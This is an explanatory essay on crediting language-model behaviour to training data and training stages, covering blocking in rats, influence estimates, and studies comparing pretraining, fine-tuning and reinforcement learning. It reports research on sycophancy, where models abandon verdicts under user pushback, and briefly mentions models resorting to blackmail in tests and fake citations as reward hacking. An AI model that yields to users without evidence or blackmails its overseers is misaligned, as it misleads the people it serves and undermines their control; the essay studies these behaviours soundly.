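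In Lewontin's example of the wall, we can measure each man's contribution by comparing what the two build together with what the other would build alone. Suppose they build 2 metres a day together, the bricklayer could stack 1 metre a day without mortar, and the mixer would build nothing alone. The mixer then adds 1 metre to the bricklayer's work, and the bricklayer adds 2 metres to the mixer's. Both figures are facts about the wall, and Lewontin's example gives no reason to doubt them.

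They are not shares, however, because they add up to 3 metres of a 2-metre wall. To get shares that add up to 2 metres, someone has to choose an order or a rule. Adding the bricklayer first gives each man 1 metre. Adding the mixer first gives him nothing and the bricklayer 2 metres. An employer dividing a bonus might average the two orders, which gives the bricklayer 1.5 metres and the mixer 0.5. That may well be fair, but the case for it depends on the employer's idea of fairness as well as on how the men built the wall.

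### How people judge responsibility

In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested whether the order of contributions affects how people assign credit and blame. In their first experiment, 41 participants assessed 32 teams in an invented sport. Each team had three athletes, who performed in turn and each scored from 0 to 10 points. A team needed 15 points to qualify for the Olympics. Participants learned that each athlete knew the earlier scores, and they rated each athlete's credit or blame for the result from 0 to 10. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

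In some teams, the first two athletes' scores had already settled the result. If those scores totaled 4 or less, the team could not qualify even with a perfect 10 from the third athlete, and if they totaled 15 or more, it had already qualified. The cleanest comparison uses eight teams in which all three athletes got the same score, so only their position differed. In a second experiment with the same scores, 78 new participants were told that the athletes did not know how their teammates had done.

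| Third athlete's rating minus the average for the first two | Result already settled | Result still open |
|---|---|---|
| Blame, athletes knew earlier scores | −1.97 | 0.11 |
| Credit, athletes knew earlier scores | −2.79 | −0.71 |
| Blame, athletes did not know | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Credit, athletes did not know | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The third athlete got noticeably less blame or credit if the result was already settled, but only when the athletes knew the scores. It made no difference whether athletes who didn't know the scores had competed in turn or all at once. Participants therefore seem to have judged what an athlete's score showed about effort and ability, since someone who knows the result is settled has a reason not to try.

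Participants also did not follow a strict sequential calculation. Under that calculation, if all three athletes score 8, the second would get all the credit for taking the team from 8 to 16, and the third would get none. But participants marked the third down by only a few points. In teams with unequal scores, a third athlete who did well got more credit and less blame than one who did badly, even when the result was already settled. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a performance would have mattered in similar situations, though they accept that participants may simply have started from the scores and adjusted.

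In three experiments, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012, *Finding fault*) found that blame also depends on how team members' tasks fit together. People blamed a team member more when a teammate had succeeded at a task that was needed alongside theirs than when a teammate had succeeded at a task that could have substituted for theirs. In the first case, the person's own success would have been more likely to change the result.

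A later cause does not always get less credit. Gerstenberg and Lagnado cite a study by Mandel that used a scenario in which someone takes a fatal dose of poison but then dies in a car crash. People name the crash as the cause of death, although the poison had already made death almost certain. As with Suzy and Billy, people consider which process actually brought about the result.

### Stating the comparison

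A disagreement about causes sometimes disappears once people state what they are comparing. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Bennett thought it absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl agree, but they count the rain as a cause of the fire's happening in June rather than in May. Hall is willing to call the rain a cause of the June fire in the sense of dependence, because without the rain no forest would have been left to burn. All of them could agree that without the rain, the forest would have burned in May.

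Questions about shares often need the same treatment. We can't say how much of the wall the mixer built until we choose an order or another rule for dividing it, but we already know there would be 1 metre less wall if the mixer had stayed at home. Similarly, the two data sources' shares of the unwanted behaviour in the earlier invented experiment depend on the order, but a developer doesn't need to choose an order to find out what retraining the current model without A would do.

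## Training in sequence: later data teaches only what earlier data left unlearned

Retraining a model without data source A can also change what it learns from B. Most learning systems adjust in proportion to their errors, so if training on A has already removed the errors that B would have corrected, the model learns little from B. Psychologists found this pattern in animals decades before anyone trained a language model.

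### Kamin's rats

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food. During some sessions, a three-minute signal came on and ended with a brief electric shock. A rat that expects the shock presses less during the signal. Kamin measured this by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal has no effect, and 0 means the rat stops pressing during the signal.

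The signal was a light, a noise or both. At the end, each rat in these four groups got only the light.

| Training (number of shocks) | Median ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| Light and noise together (8) | 0.05 |
| Noise (16), then light and noise together (8) | 0.45 |
| Light and noise together (8), then noise (16) | 0.25 |
| Noise only (24) | 0.44 |

Rats learned to fear a light after eight shocks paired with the light and a noise together. Rats that had already learned that the noise predicted a shock learned almost nothing about the light from the same eight shocks, and reacted to it about as little as rats that had never had the light paired with a shock. Psychologists call this blocking. Rats that had the noise training after the eight shocks did fear the light, though less than rats with no noise training. Control groups showed that the difference could be explained by the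 four extra days before the noise-trained rats were tested.

When Kamin added the light for 153 rats trained on the noise, their median ratio rose at once from 0.02 to 0.15, so they had noticed something. This counted against his first suspicion, that blocked rats didn't notice the light. He concluded that rats learn from a shock only if it surprises them. Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light first appeared largely removed the block, giving a ratio of 0.14. Rats that received 4 milliamps throughout stayed blocked, at 0.36.

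The blocking wasn't quite total. When Kamin later trained rats on the light alone, those that had already seen it with the noise learned a little faster than those that hadn't. One trial with the light and noise together helped them as much as eight, which fits the idea that only the first was surprising.

Blocking doesn't always appear. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, blames their methods, including the choice of signals and reliance on a single control procedure. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* reports a robust effect in mice, but a visual signal blocked learning about another only after prolonged training. The dispute matters for psychology, but in simple computer models blocking follows from arithmetic.

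### One error, shared among the cues

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea of surprise into an equation. With the notation slightly simplified from a documentation page on CRAN, the software archive for the statistics language R, it is:

change in V(i) = α(i) × β × (λ − total V)

V(i) is the strength of cue i, and total V is the summed strength of all the cues present. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. The bracketed term is the prediction error, and the same error is used to update the strength of every cue present.

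Suppose λ is 1 and α × β is 0.3 for both cues. After 16 trials with the noise alone, the noise has a strength of 0.997. When the light is added, the two cues share the remaining error of 0.003, so after eight more trials the light's strength is still less than 0.002. If the two cues appear together from the start, each ends at about 0.5. A stronger shock raises λ, which creates a new error and lets the light gain strength.

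If training on the noise and light together is followed by training on the noise alone, the noise at first predicts only half the shock, so its strength rises from 0.5 to 1. The light is absent then, so its strength stays at 0.5. The rule therefore gives the light the same strength with or without the later noise training, as Kamin's controls suggested. But in some later experiments, training one cue alone weakened the response to its absent partner, which the rule can't explain.

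### Two identical features

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a model that predicts y as w1x1 + w2x2 and has a squared error, the change after each example is:

change in w(i) = η × (y − prediction) × x(i)

where η sets the size of the step. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with weights in place of cue strengths.

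Suppose y is 1 and both weights start at 0. The developer first trains the model with feature 1 present (x1 = 1) and feature 2 absent (x2 = 0). The first weight rises to 1 and the second stays at 0. The developer then trains the model with both features present. The prediction is already 1, so the error is 0 and the weights stay at (1, 0).

If the developer trains on both features from the start, the two weights receive identical updates and stop at (1/2, 1/2), where they add up to 1. Both models make perfect predictions when both features are present, as would any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. The starting point determines which pair training reaches. For example, if the developer stops the first stage when w1 is 0.6, the second stage splits the remaining 0.4 equally between the two weights and ends at (0.8, 0.2). Kamin likewise found only a partial block when he ended the noise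 training early.

The second stage of training doesn't change the (1, 0) model, although the same data teaches an untrained model to predict y perfectly. The lack of change therefore doesn't show that the data couldn't have taught the model to predict y. Similarly, a small update during fine-tuning can mean that the base model had already learned what the fine-tuning data had to teach.

The same is true of language models, though they measure error differently. They assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the training signal is the difference between those probabilities and what came next. If the base model already gives high probability to the text in the fine-tuning examples, training on them changes the model little.

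A developer can check this with little compute by measuring the base model's error on the fine-tuning data. If the error is high and the update is still small, a short run or a low learning rate (η) is the more likely cause. A low error suggests that the model had already learned the material, but it doesn't show whether a short fine-tuning run could have taught it from scratch. The developer would have to compare whole training stages to find that out, including fine-tuning from a model that lacks the behaviour.

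### Removing a feature and training without it

Ablation shows what the finished model relies on. Switching off feature 1 in the (1, 0) model changes the prediction from 1 to 0, so ablation gives feature 1 all the credit. Retraining shows what the developer would have got without the feature. If feature 1 had been missing throughout training, the second stage would have produced weights of (0, 1) and the model would still have predicted 1, so retraining gives feature 1 no credit.

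Feature 2 is a backup cause, much like Billy's rock, but it exists only in the training data, so no test of the finished model's parts could find it.

Kamin ran a version of this comparison on rats. Animals usually lose their fear of a signal if it repeatedly comes without a shock. When he removed the rats' fear of the noise this way before the combined training, they learned to fear the light. When he removed it afterwards, they still didn't fear the light, because the training that could have taught them to was already over.

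Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found a large gap between the effects of ablation and retraining in networks that label every position in a long sequence. In one task, the network had to work out which of two populations each part of a chromosome came from. Removing the blocks of layers that let trained networks combine information from distant positions lowered accuracy on simulated chromosomes by 35.1 percentage points. Networks trained without these blocks were only 4.2 points less accurate than the full networks, so ablation lowered accuracy 8.3 times as much. On real genetic data, the reductions were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

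Normalization layers explain most of this gap more specifically than the general tendency of networks to adapt. Each removed block contained some of these layers, which rescale the network's internal values. In these networks, the layers used averages over the whole sequence, so they also carried information from distant positions. The ablation removed the long-range blocks and some of these layers together, but attributed the combined effect to the blocks.

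Tian tested this by changing only the normalization. With averages taken separately at each position, ablation lowered the score by 43.7 points and retraining by 37.4, a ratio of 1.2. With averages taken over the whole sequence, the drops were 41.0 and 4.5, a ratio of 9.1. The ratio was between 1.1 and 1.3 across the variants with no whole-sequence route, and Tian uses this range as an estimate of the gap due to ordinary adaptation and compensation.

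The large ratios are therefore a poor guide to how far ablation and retraining usually disagree, but they do illustrate the two-feature problem. A network trained without the long-range blocks learned to get much of the same information through its remaining normalization layers. The ablated network had those layers too, but it was trained with the blocks in place and got no further training after they were removed.

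### How earlier data changes the model

In the two-feature example, the order of training changes the weights but not the predictions for inputs that contain both features. In larger networks, early training can also change how well the model learns later data. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model spent the first half of training on either English or another type of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three-quarters of the updates used English and a quarter used the other type.

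At all three sizes, models that started with the other text had higher error on English at the end of training. Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias, meaning that early data impairs the learning of later data. But the models that started with English spent 87.5% of their updates on English, compared with 37.5% for the others, so the two groups differed in both the order and the amount of English. Harwani and Zheng thought each half of training was largely long enough for the models to converge. But the largest model processed only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, little more than one byte per parameter, so more English might well have helped it at any point in training.

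Replacing 30% of all updates with English examples from the later data reduced the impairment. It also raised the share of English to about 56%, so this doesn't isolate the effect of order either. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same total amount of each text and change only the order.

Their experiments with small image classifiers are more convincing. Some networks spent their first 30,000 updates on the real task and others on images with random labels. Both groups then had 120,000 more updates, three-quarters of them on the real task. Their total practice on the real task still differed, but by much less (120,000 updates against 90,000), and accuracy on it had stopped improving. Narrow networks that started with random labels remained less accurate, while in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. The narrow networks had by then lost most of their ability to reproduce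 the early labels, so early training can leave an effect even after the behaviour it taught has mostly gone.

Earlier data can also make later data more effective. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, gave two models with 86 million parameters the same 800-step course in arithmetic. The model pretrained on code then solved 130 of 200 new problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Models trained only on code or only on web text solved none, so code's advantage appeared only after the arithmetic course. Under blocking, the stronger starting point would instead have left less for the course to teach.

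### Crediting an example at the step where it appeared

Researchers who try to credit individual training examples usually ask how the model would change if training had left one example out. Retraining for every example would take far too much computation, so they estimate the answer. Influence functions, the best-known method, use only the finished model. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two copies of the same example therefore get the same score, even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end.

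Wang and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the model had skipped an example at one particular step and all the later data had stayed the same. They call this trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, and trace the idea to Hara and colleagues in 2019. For an example at step t of a run with T steps, numbered from 0, the change in the final error on a test case is approximately

η(t) × g(test) · [(I − η(T−1)H(T−1)) … (I − η(t+1)H(t+1))] g(example)

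Here g(example) is the gradient of the error on the example when the model trained on it, and g(test) is the gradient of the test error at the end of training. The product of the brackets is the combined effect of all the later steps, which can shrink or redirect the example's original update. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged, and H is how fast the gradient changes as the model's parameters change.

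The earlier model with one adjustable number, which each step of training on A moves halfway to 10, shows the effect of the brackets. If A is a single example, three steps on it take the number from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Although the first step moves the number by 5 and the last by only 1.25, skipping any one of the three leaves it at 7.5, so each has an influence of 1.25 on the final value. The two later steps each halve the first step's effect (5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25), because they would make up most of the shortfall if the first were skipped. If they had trained an unrelated part of the model instead, skipping the first step would have lowered the number by the full 5.

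The same applies to text. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing, which has less influence if many similar documents follow it than if few do. In a model with 410 million parameters, they found that average influence was high very early in training, then low for a long period, and then rose gradually towards the end. Choosing better data during only about the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout.

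*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern by measuring how far each example moved the model towards its final weights. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was highest around step 40,000 of 143,000. The studies used different models and amounts of data, but their different definitions of contribution could also produce such a disagreement. In the three-step example, measuring movement gives the first step the most credit, while skipping one step at a time gives all three the same credit.

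Nishida and colleagues also found that literary text contributed relatively more early in pretraining, while scientific and technical text contributed relatively more later. This pattern was broadly consistent across 18 training runs. It doesn't show what would happen without the literary text, because the method measures movement, not the effect of removing data. The early results are also less certain, since in the smallest model the correlation between the estimates and exact calculations was about 0.6 early in training and 0.95 late.

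An example's effect can even reverse during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) predicted that the influence of one example on another could change sign or peak sharply as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and confirmed this in a small model. In language models, changes in influence lined up with known stages of development. A single influence score for all of training would hide such changes.

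### How far back the estimates reach

These estimates are least reliable for data used earliest in training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an example's estimated influence with the result of rerunning training without it. They found that the error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, because each step adds approximation error. Existing methods were also designed for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a more complicated method. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test on GPT-2. For a newer model with a billion parameters, the correlation after this correction ranged from 0.28 at the highest learning rate to 0.67 at the lowest.

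Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they removed groups of examples and retrained. Over stretches of 100 steps, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, it was about 0.2, which they could not distinguish from chance. This is a serious problem for tracing a behaviour to a particular pretraining document, since a large model trains for far longer than these did.

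Even an accurate score may apply to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training method, the new ranking of text blocks barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). But patterns for whole types of data persisted. Worked examples, for instance, were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

With all the worked examples deleted from one stage of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of data was deleted at random. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so they may have taught the model how to format its answers as well as how to calculate. Still, this comparison is much firmer evidence about a type of data than any of the scores for individual blocks.

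*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that all these estimates keep the later training data fixed. In reinforcement learning, a model often trains on its own answers, so skipping an early example could change the answers it trains on later. An estimate that replays the original answers would miss that part of the example's influence.

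## Pretraining or fine-tuning: experiments that try to separate them

A developer may want to know which stage of training a behaviour came from, even if nobody can trace it to a particular pretraining document. The obvious experiment is the factorial design used for data sources A and B, with pretraining and fine-tuning as the two causes. This design requires four models, but developers can usually make only three of them.

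### The missing cell

Fine-tuning datasets are far too small to teach a network a language. A network fine-tuned without pretraining would produce mostly gibberish, so measuring how often it flatters users would make little sense. Developers therefore test the base model, fine-tune it and test it again. This comparison always adds pretraining first and fine-tuning second.

Suppose a base model shows a behaviour in 5% of tests, and in 30% after fine-tuning. Counting pretraining first gives it 5 points of credit and fine-tuning 25. To reverse the order, a developer could assume a score of 0% for a model fine-tuned without pretraining, since it couldn't produce the behaviour. Pretraining then gets all 30 points and fine-tuning gets none. But almost any behaviour, including correct spelling, would give the same result, so reversing the order doesn't help explain where this particular behaviour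 came from.

The base model can also be hard to test fairly, because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on programming tasks, but uses a different test set-up for each. It therefore describes the differences but does not treat them as an estimate of the effect of post-training.

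Outsiders often have no base model to test, because companies that sell access to closed models don't offer the base versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses open models for this reason. Anyone who wants to check Anthropic's account of why its Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests has the same problem.

Researchers get around the missing cell by comparing different kinds of pretraining instead of comparing pretraining with none. They can fine-tune two base models on the same data, or one base model on two datasets. Swapping base models takes little compute because someone else has already trained them, but any two base models differ in many ways at once. Adding or removing one kind of data at each stage isolates a single difference, but every version needs its own pretraining run, so researchers mostly do this with very small models.

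### Swapping base models and fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped both pretraining and fine-tuning. They studied 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement, such as preferring a medical treatment when its description gives the survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to a prompt with the biasing element added. They scored the difference from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and a positive score means the expected bias.

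Itzhak and colleagues first measured how much of a model's bias pattern is due to chance. They fine-tuned each model three times on the same data with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of general knowledge did. The bias scores averaged over the three seeds correlated with those of the publicly released versions at 0.49 for one model and 0.59 for the other. These correlations correspond to only about a quarter to a third of the variance, though Itzhak and colleagues call them strong.

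In the main experiment, which they call cross-tuning, they fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, again with three seeds. They then treated each model's bias scores as a point and tested whether models lay closer together when they shared a base model or fine-tuning data.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
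|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, while sharing fine-tuning data made them only about 4% closer. The silhouette score measures how cleanly the groups separate, up to a maximum of 1. Grouping by base model gives the better separation, but its score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap heavily. When Itzhak and colleagues compared answers to individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, the scores were 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for fine-tuning data, both statistically significant.

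They concluded that biases mainly originate in pretraining, but the usual comparison of the same models before and after fine-tuning gives a very different impression. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs influence judgements of logic, both base models scored close to zero. Fine-tuning took T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32, so counting pretraining's effect first gives fine-tuning nearly all the credit. Yet after the fine-tuning datasets were swapped, most of the T5 models still had positive scores and most of the OLMo models still had negative ones.

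These results are compatible if pretraining and fine-tuning interact, so that fine-tuning brings out a bias whose direction depends on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining creates a "latent" bias that appears only later, but they assume this bias in their causal diagram and don't measure it directly.

The bigger problem is that the experiment compares only two base models and two instruction datasets. Replacing T5 with OLMo changes the training text, the architecture and the size of the model, while replacing Flan with Tulu-2 only swaps one general-purpose instruction dataset for another. As Lewontin pointed out about genes and environments, the share credited to each cause depends on the range of each that was sampled. Fine-tuning might well have come out ahead if the base models had been nearly identical and one dataset had been full of biased reasoning.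 Extra seeds don't help, because they repeat the fine-tuning of the same two base models.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in publicly available versions of two more base models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. This makes it less likely that the result comes from their fine-tuning method, which trains only a small set of added weights. But the study still covers only four base models and three fine-tuning datasets. I read the finding as "these base models differed more than these datasets did", which is narrower than the title suggests.

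It also doesn't follow that developers have to fix biases during pretraining, because neither dataset was designed to remove them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two safety studies which found that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove later than the reverse. That finding is more relevant to where a developer should intervene, but how hard a behaviour is to remove doesn't show how much each stage contributed to it.

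### Splitting a single response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a measure that needs no further training and works on a single prompt. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running set of numbers, the hidden state, which eventually determines the next piece of text. To calculate TuCo, short for "tuning contribution", an analyst runs the fine-tuned model and gives its hidden state x at each layer to the matching layer of the base model as well:

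pretraining part = base layer's output on x

fine-tuning part = fine-tuned layer's output on x − base layer's output on x

The two parts add up to the fine-tuned layer's output whatever the layers compute, so the split is exact by definition. The analyst then adds up each part over all the layers, at the last position in the prompt:

TuCo = size of fine-tuning total ÷ (size of pretraining total + size of fine-tuning total)

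An exact split can still depend on the choice of reference. Suppose a model has two layers and its hidden state is a single number, starting at 1. In the base model, each layer adds the current number to itself, which gives 2 and then 4. Fine-tuning changes only the first layer, which now adds twice the current number. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer therefore turns 1 into 3, and the second adds 3 to make 6.

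At the first layer, the pretraining part is 1 and the fine-tuning part is 1. At the second, the base and fine-tuned layers are identical, so the whole output of 3 counts as pretraining. The pretraining parts add up to 4, so TuCo is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. But fine-tuning raised the final number by 2, from 4 to 6. Half of that increase passed through the unchanged second layer, so it counts as pretraining.

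The base model is the reference. At each layer, pretraining gets credit for what the base layer would have done with the same input, and fine-tuning gets credit for the rest, including any interaction between them. Reversing the order isn't possible here either, because the fine-tuning part consists of corrections to the base layers. Keeping it and deleting the pretraining part would not produce a model fine-tuned without pretraining.

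Nuti and colleagues checked that the fine-tuning part affects behaviour by making it up to 25% larger or smaller at every layer. Enlarging it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. They took this to mean that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs. But fine-tuning could also have amplified something the base model had already learned, and the split can't distinguish between these explanations.

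TuCo was usually higher for chats than for ordinary web text, as expected, and lower for prompts designed to get around safety training. But it measures internal activity, which can change without changing the answer. When Nuti and colleagues added more and more examples of refusals to a prompt, TuCo kept rising after the model had begun to refuse.

### Following sycophancy through training

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use these to see when a behaviour appeared, as well as whether the base model had it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 741 checkpoints from 30 models to study sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence.

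In each test, the model reads a short account of something the narrator did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers supply the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Yielding is measured by how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

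Most models already yielded before post-training. The median change from base to released model was 11 percentage points, in either direction. This counts against the common view that post-training creates sycophancy by rewarding agreement.

However, training before post-training can include instruction data, which is more typical of fine-tuning. In OLMo-3 7B, the developers introduced this data at the start of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and yielding jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps. In Apertus v1 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Dividing training into only what comes before and after the start of post-training would credit pretraining for the rise in OLMo-3 and fine-tuning for the rise in Apertus, although instruction data may have caused both.

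Huang and Cai also tested whether the questions an earlier checkpoint yielded on predicted those the released model yielded on, scoring the prediction from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect). The base model's median score was 0.03. For six models that shared a base with others, the checkpoint after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The best score from a differently trained model with the same base was 0.44.

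Models with the same base can therefore have different weaknesses. On the peanut question, disagreement raised the chance that Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict from 12% to 94%. It raised the chance only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own model, which has the same Llama 3.1 base. Auditors who test one model can't assume that a close relative fails on the same questions.

Huang and Cai first entered the responses a checkpoint gave without pressure, and then its pattern of yielding, to avoid counting questions on which a model changes its mind anyway. The median of 0.03 is therefore only the credit the base model's pattern gets when it enters last, as in a sequential regression. It doesn't mean that base models reveal almost nothing about the final pattern. Within a single model, the responses without pressure accounted for a median of 71% of the variation between moral questions in the effect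 of one common form of disagreement.

A good prediction from the preference-training checkpoint also doesn't identify a cause, because that checkpoint comes shortly before the released model and should resemble it. The comparison shows when the pattern formed, but the data, training method and length of training all changed between stages, and any of them could be responsible.

These results are more consistent with those on cognitive biases than they seem. Itzhak and colleagues found that sharing a base makes models somewhat more alike, and Huang and Cai found that such models can still differ a lot. An exception was a group of five models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, without supervised fine-tuning, for which the base model's score was between 0.33 and 0.94.

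### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Reinforcement learning may change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. The dispute concerns training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct.

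Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average success on the first attempt rises from 2% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solves each about 92% of the time, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

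Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

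Lucky guesses don't seem to account for the base models' success. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that one base model solved in a school mathematics test, it produced at least one correct chain of reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k tested, so the measure can detect new abilities.

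Yue and colleagues treat the comparison with a base model that gets hundreds of attempts as decisive. By that measure, reinforcement learning contributes nothing or lowers performance when added last. When the same two models are compared on one attempt, its contribution is large and positive. Single-attempt performance matters to a user who sees only one answer, but it can't show whether the ability is new.

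Critics have raised several objections to using pass@k to decide whether pretraining or fine-tuning gets the credit. One is that an average can hide which problems the model became able to solve and which it lost the ability to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable.

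A model can also fail because it reaches the length limit before it finishes its answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. This removes failures due to length, but a base model with a 10% chance of solving the problem on each attempt would still fail all eight 43% of the time.

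The starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning increased pass@k when applied directly to base models, and attributed the usual narrowing to earlier supervised fine-tuning. Earlier fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in mathematics experiments that also started from base models.

Studies of the models' internals haven't resolved the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that were linked to reasoning and emerged only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since a model could gain some features while others stay the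 same.

### Controlling every stage

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a released model's pretraining data contained, so a skill that seems new after fine-tuning may already have been there. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

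On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, provided that its training problems (11 to 14 operations) were only slightly harder than those in pretraining.

The training method helps explain this. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the method reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. The model therefore learns little from problems it already mastered in pretraining, much as in blocking, and nothing from problems far beyond the base model's ability.

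Zhang and colleagues also varied the pretraining data while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. Half of the reinforcement learning used problems set in a context that appeared in pretraining only in simple two-operation problems, if at all. When those simple problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that context. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, a result that required both the simple examples and the later training.

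In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a puzzle in which a model shortens a string of symbols step by step according to fixed rules. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained by reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step, and they found that the trained model had learned valid shortcuts that combined several basic steps into one, although it had seen only the basic steps in pretraining.

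These problems were hard because the ordinary solution didn't fit within the length limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them the ordinary way. The shortcuts are good evidence of a new method, but weaker evidence that the problems were beyond the base model.

Pretraining still influenced whether the shortcuts appeared. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two base models pretrained on the same proportion of shortening steps, but these steps followed one another more often in one model's data. Reinforcement learning produced far more shortcuts in that model than in the other. They also tested Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 logic problems that were too long for the ordinary method, with 16 attempts at each. The original model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

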